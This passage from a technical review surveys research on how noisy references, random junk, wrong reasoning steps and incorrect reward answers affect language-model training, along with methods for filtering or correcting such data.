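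After training on word-by-word German references for English sentences, the model also translated German into English just as literally. Where the correct English was "That really bothers me, I must say", it wrote "The find I honestly said very annoying", following the German word for word. It did much the same with Chinese, although that training set contained no Chinese.

Errors in the source text did far less damage, presumably because the model still learned to produce good text. Word-by-word references also did less damage in Hausa, which was almost absent from Llama-2's pretraining data, than in German. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned too little Hausa to pick up the pattern. If they are right, a more capable model may learn some kinds of reference error more readily.

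Even correct references can contain a misleading pattern. A model fine-tuned only on English references learned to write English rather than to translate. When asked to translate from English into another language, it often repeated the source sentence. Adding machine-translation errors to the source side of the training data improved its results when translating out of English.

Two other studies support the view that language models can use imperfect translation data. *A Recipe of Parallel Corpora Exploitation for Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) found that 10,000 noisy pairs still improved BLOOM-7B1, an openly available multilingual model, and that removing bad translations improved it further.

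In the same paper, also checking each sentence's language added only 0.1% on average. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) studies translation pairs mixed into a model's training text. Filtering out the worse pairs clearly improved English-to-Chinese translation, slightly improved English-to-Indonesian, and made no difference in the other directions.

These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and none of the four studies added copied references, the noise that did the most harm in 2018. Copies might harm a pretrained model less, since it can already translate, but Llama-2 learned word-by-word translation quickly, which is a reason to doubt this.

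### Random junk in pretraining text

Web crawls also contain meaningless text, such as pages decoded with the wrong character set. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, imitated it with sequences of random tokens. They drew the tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 and made roughly 100 of them more frequent, as in real meaningless text. They then pretrained GPT-2-sized models (124 million parameters) on OpenWebText (about 8 billion tokens), with random tokens making up 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the data.

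Training on 5% junk raised the log loss on clean text by only 0.2%, and training on 20% raised it by about 1%. Part of this increase arose because models trained on junk had seen less clean text after the same number of steps. Simple classifiers built on the models' internal features did about equally well in every case, averaging 71.2% accuracy without junk and 71.3% with 20%.

In their explanation, Ru and colleagues assume that no opening passage occurs in both clean text and junk, so a model can treat the two separately. Their proof considers a model that gives up some probability, ε, on clean text in order to predict junk better. Because random tokens are so hard to predict, the model gains only ε/k on the junk, where k is very large. Below a certain share of junk, the gain never makes up for the loss, and the best model for the mixture is the best model for clean text. Above that share,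 the best model gives up some probability on clean text, but much less than the share of junk would suggest.

Junk inside otherwise good text does more damage. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained the same size of model on the same corpus but replaced individual target tokens with random ones. The context still contained the original words, so it gave no sign that the next target would be wrong. When half the targets were random, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, even though training was extended so that the model saw as many correct targets as before.

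The rise in loss is close to what the log loss formula predicts, though Peng and Jin call the result remarkable resilience. If a share e of targets is random, a model that fits the data perfectly gives each true next token about (1 − e) times its usual probability and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. Its loss on clean text then rises by about −ln(1 − e). For e = 0.5, the predicted rise is 0.69, compared with a measured rise of 0.72.

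They also ran a comparison that kept the amount of training fixed and replaced correct targets with random ones. The last column of the table uses the same formula.

| Random share of targets | Loss on clean text | Measured rise | Rise predicted by −ln(1 − e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.865 | – | – |
| 9% | 2.976 | 0.111 | 0.095 |
| 23% | 3.165 | 0.300 | 0.262 |
| 33% | 3.346 | 0.481 | 0.405 |
| 50% | 3.653 | 0.788 | 0.693 |

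Most of the rise therefore comes from the model assigning probability to junk. The remainder, at most about 0.1, comes from everything else, including the loss of half the correct targets. As with scattered spelling mistakes, the effect a user would notice depends on the decoding method. Always taking the most probable token might work nearly as well as before, but sampling from a model that fit the 50% mixture perfectly would produce a random token about half the time.

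The same formula shows how much less harm junk does when it is recognisable. If the models in Ru and colleagues' study could not have detected where the junk was, 20% junk would have raised the loss by about 0.22, or roughly 8% of a typical loss for this model and corpus. The measured increase was about 1%.

### Why random errors cancel, and when they do not

After each batch of examples, training adjusts the model's weights using the average of the changes computed from those examples. Peng and Jin compared these changes for correct and corrupted examples. The changes from two correct examples tended to be similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For two corrupted examples, or one of each kind, the average was about 0.001. Changes in unrelated directions partly cancel when averaged, so larger batches help. With half the examples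 corrupted, doubling the batch size from four to eight raised the ratio of correct signal to noise from 2.96 to 3.83.

Training at the normal batch size failed to converge once a third of the targets were random, and the team had to double the batch size. When half were random, they used batches twelve times as large.

Systematic errors all push in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them. Peng and Jin show this with image classifiers, where labels are easy to control. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy was still 85% when half the labels were random wrong ones, but 41% when the wrong label was always the next class in the list. With a third of the labels wrong, the two kinds of noise gave almost the same accuracy, 89% and 88%. Accuracy fell sharply only when the systematic wrong label was as common as the right one, so that the data no longer showed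 which was correct.

Peng and Jin also tested faulty text instead of random tokens. They trained translation and summarisation models from scratch on 287,113 examples each, replacing up to half the references with the output of a barely trained model. The loss rose by 0.80 (31.5%) for translation and 0.61 (17.9%) for summarisation. The percentages exaggerate the gap because the summarisation model started from a higher loss. They argue that a long source, such as a news article, protects a model by giving it more information. This may explain some of the difference, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

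### When junk makes training fail

Average loss does not measure whether training runs collapse. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the loss rises sharply and stays high, which can waste an expensive training run. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest point for at least 600 steps. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 random seeds for each set-up, and none of the runs on clean text diverged.

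Junk drawn from a small set of tokens was the most harmful. When junk made up 55% of the data, a model of 540 million parameters diverged much more often if the random tokens came from a list of five than if they came from the full vocabulary of 200,000. Whether the five were common or rare in ordinary text made almost no difference. Real junk is often this narrow. A hash code, for example, uses only digits and a few letters. Zhang and colleagues argue that Ru and colleagues saw no divergence because they drew their junk from the whole vocabulary. The difference in model size may also have contributed.

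Inserting junk between the words of a text made training diverge more often than overwriting words with it, even though overwriting destroys good text. With five-token junk, none of the 20 runs of the 540-million-parameter model diverged when junk was 30% of the data, and all of them did at 70%. Making a model wider had little effect, but adding layers made it much more likely to diverge. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs when junk was only 5% of the data.

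The attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, differed depending on why training diverged. The maximum score exceeded about 1,800 early in training when junk caused the divergence, and about 4,000 when the cause was too high a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). A developer can use this to judge whether the data or the settings are at fault.

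QK-layernorm, which rescales the vectors the model uses to compute attention scores, stopped every divergence, even at 70% junk. But among runs that stayed stable without it, those with more junk still had a higher loss on clean text, and Zhang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data first.

Random junk therefore does little harm when it makes up a small share of the data, appears in stretches that the model can recognise, and contains a wide range of tokens. It becomes harmful when it is mixed into good text, when it displaces text that the model needed, or when a few tokens recur in a deep model without safeguards. Junk that does little harm still uses computing time, which is one reason developers filter web text anyway.

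Low loss is also an incomplete guide to how useful a model is. Ru and colleagues trained one model on data containing 5% junk from a narrow band of the vocabulary. It had a lower loss on clean text than the model trained with 5% broader junk, but linear classifiers built on its features averaged 69.8%, against 71.2% for the model trained without junk. The gap vanished with a slightly more complex classifier, so the harm may be small.

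### A limit from theory

Theorists have asked whether noise can make correct generation impossible. In a game devised by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, an opponent picks a language from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one, and an algorithm must eventually produce only new, correct strings. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) lets the opponent add false strings. It proves that a single false string can make the task impossible for some collections if the algorithm must succeed by a time that does not depend on the order of the strings. Under this condition, any larger finite number of false strings makes the task impossible for no further collections. The affected collections are uncountably large, and earlier work had shown that the task remains possible for countable ones with any finite amount of noise. Web data resembles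 a different case, in which false strings never stop arriving. Li and Zhang cite a proof that success is then guaranteed for every countable collection only if the share of false strings shrinks towards zero, which does not happen when a crawler keeps collecting pages of the same quality.

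## Wrong steps and wrong answers in reasoning data

A reasoning example contains a question, usually some working, and a final answer. Errors in the working do little harm unless later steps build on them. One small model learned addition perfectly from solutions in which 70% of the digits were wrong, but it failed completely once enough errors carried through to later lines. In reinforcement learning, the recorded answer determines which of the model's attempts earn a reward, and researchers disagree about how much its correctness matters. The most careful comparison found that training only on wrong answers lowers accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

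### Errors that stay put and errors that spread

Language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, called chain of thought. Developers teach this by fine-tuning on worked solutions, many of which come from other models and contain mistakes. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) measured the effect of such mistakes on arithmetic, where a program can write out the steps and add errors at any chosen rate. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, on 20,000 of these solutions, or traces, and tested it on 1,000 new problems.

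Static noise alters digits or deletes lines after the program has finished the trace, so the rest of the trace is unchanged. Dynamic noise alters a number during the calculation, and later steps use the altered number. The table shows both in a simplified trace for 27 + 15, where the sum of the units becomes 38 instead of 12.

| Step | No noise | Static noise | Dynamic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the units, 7 + 5 | 12 | 38 | 38 |
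| Write down | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Carry | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Add the tens, 2 + 1 + carry | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Answer | 42 | 42 | 68 |

The model still learned addition perfectly with static noise in 70% of the digits of every training trace, but it learned nothing at 90%. This is partly because of how often the correct digit still appears. If an altered digit is equally likely to become any of the nine others, then at 70% noise the correct digit appears 30% of the time and each wrong one only about 8%. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so the data no longer shows which is right.

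Counting can't be the whole explanation, because it applies equally to a model trained on answers alone, which did much worse. That model's accuracy fell in proportion to the share of noisy examples and reached zero when all of them were noisy. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the steps help because each is simple enough to learn from few examples (1,000 clean traces were enough for addition) and because the model can base each new token on several earlier ones. In the static trace above, the 2 follows from the 7 and the 5 in the question, regardless of the line in between. In the dynamic trace, every later line agrees with the 38, and only the question contradicts it.

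For dynamic noise, the team applied the noise to every trace and varied the chance that the program altered each new number. Above 50%, the model failed at all the tasks: addition, mixed arithmetic and finding the median of a list. Above 30%, it could no longer reliably learn to divide by two, which it needed for the median. These percentages can't be compared directly with those for static noise, because a single early error spoils much of a dynamic trace. If a trace creates ten numbers and each has a 30% chance of alteration, only about 3% of traces are free of errors. Dynamic errors can also make a trace much longer, so the correct steps are harder to find.

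Static noise did more damage when the traces skipped some steps. The multiplication traces gave the results of additions without showing how to get them, and the model trained on noisy versions often got those additions wrong. Gaps that differed from trace to trace did more harm than removing all the intermediate steps. Deleting 75% of the lines from every addition trace cut accuracy to 60%, while deleting all the intermediate lines left it at 91%.

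Havrilla and Iyer expect solutions written by large models to contain mostly static noise, because such models tend to get the method right and make mistakes in the details. This seems optimistic, because a model that miscalculates a step will often continue from the wrong value, which is what dynamic noise simulates.

### Contaminated answers in small models

In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) studied ordinary questions and answers instead of arithmetic. They fine-tuned 23 models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 11,265 examples, after altering 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers. The altered answers had their characters or words in reverse order, belonged to a different question, or kept the requested form but contradicted the request.

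Answers to the wrong question did the least damage. When they made up 25% of the data, average accuracy was about 80%, close to the instruction-tuned models' 81% before this training. Accuracy fell gradually as their share grew, reaching zero only when every answer was irrelevant. These mismatches are random, like the shuffled translation pairs described earlier.

Reversed text had a far stronger effect. When 25% of the training answers were reversed, the models reversed nearly all of their own. Even after the team restored the outputs to normal order for scoring, average accuracy was only about 45% for reversed words and close to zero for reversed characters.

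A model that matched its training data would reverse only a quarter of its answers. The extra reversals may have the same cause as copied sentences in translation. A reversed answer usually starts with the punctuation mark that normally ends it, while normal answers can begin with many different words, so a full stop may be the most probable first token.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, generated the contradictory answers. For example, when asked to continue a customer's side of a pleasant chat, it wrote a reply declining any help and saying goodbye. Larger models more readily learned to give such answers, which Scaria and colleagues call a "capability curse". Phi-4 Mini lost the most accuracy, but it also had the most to lose because it started highest, at 96.6%. The result fits the finding that Llama-2 learned word-by-word translation faster in German than in Hausa, a language in which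 it had little ability.

### How a wrong answer steers reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind that uses recorded answers, needs no worked solutions. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the recorded one and 0 if it does not. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each attempt with a group of attempts at the same question:

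advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the recorded answer to 7 × 8 is 54, and a weak model answers 54 in ten of 16 attempts and 56 in the other six. The wrong attempts get an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones get −1.29, so training makes the correct answer less probable.

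If the recorded answer were 731, probably none of the attempts would match it. Every reward and advantage would then be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong answer active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. In supervised fine-tuning, however, every wrong reference adds to the loss, whether or not the model would have written it.

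Researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base model on 800 mathematics problems, varying the share with wrong answers. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Share of wrong answers | Average accuracy, inactive | Average accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Inactive answers mainly waste questions. Even with 90% inactive answers, the model stayed well above its starting point, whereas with 90% active answers it ended up below that point. At 50%, the two kinds did similar damage in mathematics, but on three benchmarks of other subjects the model averaged 57.2% with inactive answers and 49.1% with active ones.

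### The dispute over incorrect answers

A surprising result in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggested that the recorded answers hardly mattered. The team trained another Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding incorrect answers by 24.1, giving rewards at random by 21.4, and rewarding any answer placed in the requested box by 13.8.

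The researchers thought training had brought out habits from pretraining, such as writing Python code to work through a problem, and did not conclude that wrong answers teach mathematics. The model wrote such code in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more after training with the flawed rewards. Llama and OLMo models, which didn't write code this way or did it badly, gained little from flawed rewards or got worse.

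Zhu and Kang checked 20 answers from the same set of supposedly incorrect answers by hand and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers but the dataset recorded only one, and sometimes the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in another format. To find the other correct answers in the set, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question, compared the supposedly incorrect answers with these lists, and used GPT-5 to judge cases that the comparison program might have missed. They removed 16.4% of the set, leaving 12,769 questions. They found no errors in a final sample of 100 judgements.

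That share is believable, since checking programs often reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. Most of the correct ones used a different language, format or notation.

Zhu and Kang then trained the same Qwen model on the cleaned set. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers. On two other sets of competition problems, AIME and AMC, it was 10.0 and 8.5 points lower. Accuracy was no better than after training with rewards for the answer box alone. The average loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

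The hidden correct answers explain only part of the earlier result. Models trained on incorrect answers scored 5 points below those trained on correct ones in the original experiment and 9 points below after the cleaning, so the hidden correct answers added perhaps 4 points, though the training settings also differed somewhat. The answer-box finding also supports Shao and colleagues' suggestion that incorrect answers may work like a format reward. But the newer evidence is stronger on whether wrong answers are nearly as good as right ones, because the labels had been checked and some of the test problems were published after the model.

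The model's gains from wrong answers were also narrow. It did better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when it had several attempts and a problem counted as solved if any of them was right. Its solutions to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens, against 1,343 after training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang attribute this to a loop of confirmation bias. The wrong answers were ones the model already tended to give, so it received 149% more reward than on correct answers and had little incentive to explore.

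### Random answers and random rewards

Training on random recorded answers harmed the model more than training on its own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used random integers from 1 to 1,000 as the recorded answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though they stopped training early. This drop is surprising because most of these answers should be inactive and so teach the model little.

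The advantage formula may explain this. If only one of 16 attempts matches the random number, it gets an advantage of +3.87, while the other 15, including any correct ones, get −0.26. Training would then strongly reward chance mistakes on the few questions that produce any learning signal. This is a conjecture that nobody seems to have tested.

The coin tosses in *Spurious Rewards* are a different kind of noise because they reward correct and incorrect attempts equally often. Researchers still disagree about why they help. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one update can change the probability of a token. They show that clipping can favour what the model already tends to write, and they found no reliable improvement from the coin tosses without it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly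 changes how varied the model's output is.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises the starting model and the prompt. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the strings. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

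Some of the gain may not come from better reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few examples in its prompt, which requires no extra training. The Qwen model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without extra training when its answers had to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The test problems may also have been in its training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the model was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

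In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, the abstract no longer gives the gain from incorrect answers, and it warns that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

### How much depends on the model and the data

Wrong answers appear less harmful in other tests. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Llama got worse when 50% or more were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph problems. Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising them.

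This is consistent with Zhu and Kang, who compared noisy training with clean training, not with no training. A model can improve a good deal from noisy data and still perform worse than it would have with correct answers. Zhu and Kang measured a modest loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise, and the loss should be smaller for mathematics data with as few wrong answers as the audit found in OpenMathReasoning.

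The practical harm is much clearer in BIRD, the collection of questions and database queries, where human annotators introduced the errors. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples, then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher in accuracy on a test set that other researchers had corrected separately.

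The experiment does not show how the errors harmed the models. Some of the wrong queries probably caused wrong attempts to be rewarded, while others matched nothing the models wrote and so wasted a question. Training on only the 228 examples that were right from the start would help to separate these two effects. If that worked as well as training on the full original set, the wrong examples were useless rather than harmful.

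### Why corrections to the reward failed

Several algorithms try to correct for wrong rewards without finding the wrong answers. They start from two error rates: the share of incorrect attempts that earn a reward, ρ⁺, and the share of correct attempts that do not, ρ⁻. An incorrect attempt then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one 1 − ρ⁻. The difference between them is the signal that remains:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

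If J is positive, training should still move in the right direction, only more slowly. With 40% of rewards flipped, J is 0.2, and Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, J is zero, and the model learned nothing. J does not fully predict the outcome, though, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4.

If both rates are known, replacing each reward with (reward − ρ⁺)/J gives the true reward on average. A variant, policy gradient with forward correction (PGFC), needs only ρ⁻. PGFC raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% in an experiment where the checking program rejected correct answers in certain formats. Gupta and Joshi report that it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checking programs.

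PGFC did not help with wrong recorded answers. Zhu and Kang tested it and four other modified algorithms on mathematics data with 50% wrong answers, and gave PGFC the true error rate. No algorithm beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct answers. Models trained with PGFC on the original BIRD examples were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected examples, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with PGFC than without it.

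The corrections assume that errors affect attempts independently, at a known average rate, but a wrong recorded answer affects every attempt at its question in the same way. In the 7 × 8 example, the program rewards all the attempts that give 54 and none that give 56, so J for that question is −1, whatever the average for the dataset. A correction based on the average treats all unrewarded attempts alike, so it can't separate the correct attempts that give 56 from the wrong ones, and it still favours 54.

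Gupta and Joshi use this difference to explain why some studies found RLVR robust to noise and another found noise destructive. The studies that found it robust flipped rewards at random, while the other used the model's own errors. The measured losses are closer than "robust" and "destructive" suggest. Random flips at 40% lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 3.8 points, and wrong answers at 50% lowered it by a little over 3, though the models differed. The kind of noise matters for whether a correction works, but at moderate rates it may matter less for how much accuracy the model loses.

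Yang and colleagues had more success with online label refinement, which changes the recorded answers during training. It replaces a recorded answer with the model's most common one if that answer is becoming more frequent and has stayed the most common over time. The method relies on the model getting better at the mislabelled questions as it learns from the others. With 50% active wrong answers, it raised average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks from 35.5% to 41.9%. Selecting the examples with the lowest loss, a common remedy in other kinds of training, lowered accuracy to 18.1%. In GRPO, a low loss often means only that the model's attempts at a question were all right or all wrong, which leaves it nothing to learn from.

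Online label refinement probably would not repair the data in the dispute. Its theory assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the recorded wrong one. The wrong answers in *Spurious Rewards* were the ones the model gave most often, so a method that relies on the majority answer would tend to keep them. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained only on its own majority answers improved at first, then deteriorated rapidly as the share of correct labels kept falling. Leaving out the wrong labels stabilised it, but that required knowing which ones were wrong.

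## Removing bad examples before training

Filtering is the simplest remedy for noisy references. It works well when faulty examples are easy to recognise and good ones are plentiful, but often one of these conditions is not met. Depending on the test used, a filter can keep almost all of a news summary dataset or little more than half of it. Many methods for selecting instruction data do no better than a random sample of the same size. Filtering web text saves much computation, but a large enough model trained for long enough can do better on unfiltered text.

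### Scores and thresholds

In almost every filter, a program scores each example, and the model trains only on those above a threshold. Developers can set the threshold as a fixed value, such as a probability of 0.5, or as a share of the data, such as the top 10%.

A filter can fail by keeping bad examples or by discarding good ones. For instance, a filter that kept only one excellent document out of a billion would keep no bad examples but discard nearly all the useful data. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, therefore ask that the kept data be much better than the dataset as a whole and the discarded data much worse.

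Suppose 800 of 1,000 references are sound, and a filter keeps 500, of which 475 are sound. The filter has cut noise in the training set from 20% to 5%, but it has also discarded 325 of the 800 sound references, about 41%. For a translation system, this loss is clearly worth accepting if the faulty references are copied source sentences, but it may not be if they are shuffled pairs, which do far less harm.

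No score measures quality exactly, so the top-ranked examples include some that are very good and some that were scored too high by mistake. A stricter threshold makes the selection depend more on whatever inflates the score.

### Entity and entailment filters for summaries

A simple test of a summary is whether the names, dates and numbers in it also occur in the source. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) used such a test to filter news datasets in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. The filter kept 99% of CNN/DM, whose summaries usually have several sentences, but only 66% of XSum, whose summaries have one. Nan and colleagues found that filtering reduced the number of invented names in the trained models' summaries.

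*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports that around 30% of CNN/DM summaries contain entities that are not in the article. This is compatible with the 99% figure if the filter deletes only the sentence with the unmatched entity, because a CNN/DM summary usually has other sentences left. An XSum summary has only one sentence, so deleting it removes the whole summary.

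*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) tests dropping either the faulty sentence or the whole example. On CNN articles, dropping only the faulty sentence lowered the rate of hallucinated entities by 26.8%. On XSum, the method that worked was dropping the whole example, which lowered the rate by only 3.3%. The filter therefore removed less of each faulty example and helped more on CNN, which has longer summaries.

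Other results on XSum are more encouraging. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* found that filtering raised the share of output entities that appear in the source on every dataset tested. The gains were largest on XSum and arXiv papers, where the original references had the most unsupported entities.

The same paper also describes an error that an entity filter might not prevent. The summariser PEGASUS added "Ivan Watson" to a summary of an article about Americans in Yemen that never mentions him. Watson is a CNN correspondent whose name occurs in other training articles about Yemen. If the summaries of those articles are faithful, the filter would keep them, and the model could still learn to associate Watson with Yemen.

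The entity test also misses entities that are in the source but used wrongly in the summary, such as a number that belongs to a different event. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, annotators found this fault in 1.9% of 2,838 entities from model-written XSum summaries. Many of the unsupported entities were true. For example, one summary mentions "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", while the article says only "Mr Juncker". A strict entity filter would discard a reference like this, although many readers would find the extra detail helpful.

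Simple word matching detected unsupported entities almost as accurately as a trained classifier (92.9% against 93.1%). It was less accurate than the classifier at judging whether an entity was true (81.3% against 91.0%). Both comparisons exclude entities that the summaries took from the source but used wrongly. Word matching is therefore adequate if every fact must come from the source, but not if the goal is to remove only falsehoods.

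An entailment filter checks the whole claim, not just the names in it. *mFACE* (2022) applied one to XLSum, a collection of news summaries in 45 languages, and counted a summary as entailed if a model put the probability of entailment above 0.5. The share that passed ranged from 28% in Punjabi to 69% in Japanese, and was below half in all but three languages. In Scottish Gaelic, only 557 of 1,313 examples remained, and the paper warns that training on such a small set may make the summaries worse even if it makes them more factual.

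The differences between languages may come partly from the filter. A model that is worse at Punjabi than Japanese could wrongly reject more Punjabi summaries, and we can't tell from the percentages alone whether this happened or the references really differ.

A stricter test can also change which dataset looks cleaner. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) filtered by factual consistency scores and kept 54% of CNN/DM and 58% of XSum. CNN/DM had looked almost clean under the entity test. How much data filtering removes therefore depends as much on the test and its threshold as on the references. When most references fail, as in hospital records, the loss is hard to accept, and correcting the references may be the better choice.

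### Filters for translations

Most translation pipelines first apply rules that remove sentence pairs in the wrong language, pairs whose two sentences differ greatly in length, and pairs in which one side copies the other. The remaining pairs still need to be scored on whether the two sentences mean the same thing.

One widely used score is cross-entropy, the average log loss per word under a translation model. Developers train one model in each direction on cleaner data, and combine how surprising each sentence is given the other:

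score = |H(y | x) − H(x | y)| + ½ × [H(y | x) + H(x | y)]

H(y | x) is the cross-entropy of the reference given the source, and H(x | y) is the reverse. Lower scores are better. With made-up figures, a good pair might have cross-entropies of 2.0 and 2.2, for a score of 2.3. A long German sentence with the English reference "And" might have an H(y | x) of 4.0 and an H(x | y) of 7.0, because the German can't be reconstructed from one word. The filter would discard this pair, which would score 8.5.

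The score is much less sensitive to small errors. If a wrong number in a 30-word sentence adds 6 to the total log loss, it adds only 0.2 to the average, which is less than the difference between a literal translation and a free one. The filter may therefore keep a fluent mistranslation and reject a good but unusual one. It also reproduces the biases of the models that compute the score. A model that has learned to assign high probability to copies of the source, like those Ott and colleagues studied, would score them as excellent translations, so the rules have to remove them first.

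Quality estimation models instead learn from human ratings of translations and predict a rating for a new pair without needing a second, trusted translation. They can in principle detect a wrong number or an omission that hardly changes the cross-entropy. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, describe COMET and MetricX, two families of such models, as established tools for filtering translation data. They also cite later work showing that the filters can pass unintended biases on to systems trained on the filtered data. Such biases matter more than random filtering mistakes, which do little beyond wasting a sentence pair, because a consistent preference changes what the translation system learns.

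### Choosing instruction data

Instruction data pairs requests with good answers. Language models now write much of it, so datasets are large and repetitive, and researchers often select examples as much to save time as to remove errors.

In 2023, LIMA popularised the idea that a small training set might be enough. Its developers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hand-picked examples, and Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) report in *T-SHIRT* that it outperformed models trained on far more data. AlpaGasus then replaced human selection with an OpenAI model that graded each example. A strong grader can recognise an answer that ignores the request or contains an obvious mistake, but it is less reliable on errors it would make itself, and using it to grade a large dataset is expensive.

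Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is a cheaper score that needs only the probabilities from a small model such as GPT-2. It compares how predictable the answer y is with and without the instruction x:

IFD = perplexity(y | x) / perplexity(y)

Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per token. If the instruction lowers the average log loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the IFD is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. Selection methods prefer examples with high scores, on the theory that a model has more to learn from answers that the instruction does little to help it predict. They discard examples that score 1 or more, because the instruction did not lower the loss.

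This leaves a narrow margin between the best examples and useless ones. An answer to the wrong question, whose log loss falls only from 2.00 to 1.99 when the model sees the instruction, has an IFD of 0.99 and ranks near the top. In a thought experiment by Fu and colleagues, no single token depends much on the instruction, yet the IFD is still 0.99. Seeing the instruction changed GPT-2's log probability by no more than 0.01 for about 22% of answer tokens in the Alpaca-GPT-4 dataset. The score can also depend on wording. In one example, replacing "average" with "mean" made it drop sharply.

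Their own method counts only the tokens that the instruction affects most. It then adds small random changes to each example and favors examples whose scores stay high and stable. Training on the 5% of the data it selected beat training on the full dataset by up to 5.48 points, averaged over eight benchmarks.

When a model trained on selected data beats one trained on the full dataset, the gain may come from the smaller size of the selected set rather than from good selection. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) compared several ways of choosing 10% of two instruction datasets, and all of them beat the full dataset when GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers. IFD did well, and in one case best. But the comparison included no random 10%, so some or all of the gain shared by all the methods could come from training on less data.

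*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) provides evidence for this possibility. It compared training on random samples of 10,000 examples with training on the full datasets, which had 52,000 to 100,000 examples, and averaged the random-sample results over five runs. For one of its two models, the random samples gave higher scores than the full data on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. For the other model, the full data gave scores 1.1 to 1.6 points higher. Both models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the one that did better with less data may have had little to gain from further tuning and could have been harmed by it.

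Han and Huang also tested whether difficult examples are useful, measuring usefulness by how much an example in the prompt helped a model with related requests. Of the most difficult tenth of examples, only 10.1% were also in the most useful tenth on one dataset, and 14.4% on the other. Chance would give 10%. Across all examples, difficulty and usefulness were somewhat correlated (0.39 and 0.26), so high difficulty is at best a weak sign of a good example. The abstract calls the correlation negative, which these figures contradict.

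The fairest test compares selected and random sets of equal size, and here the record is mixed:

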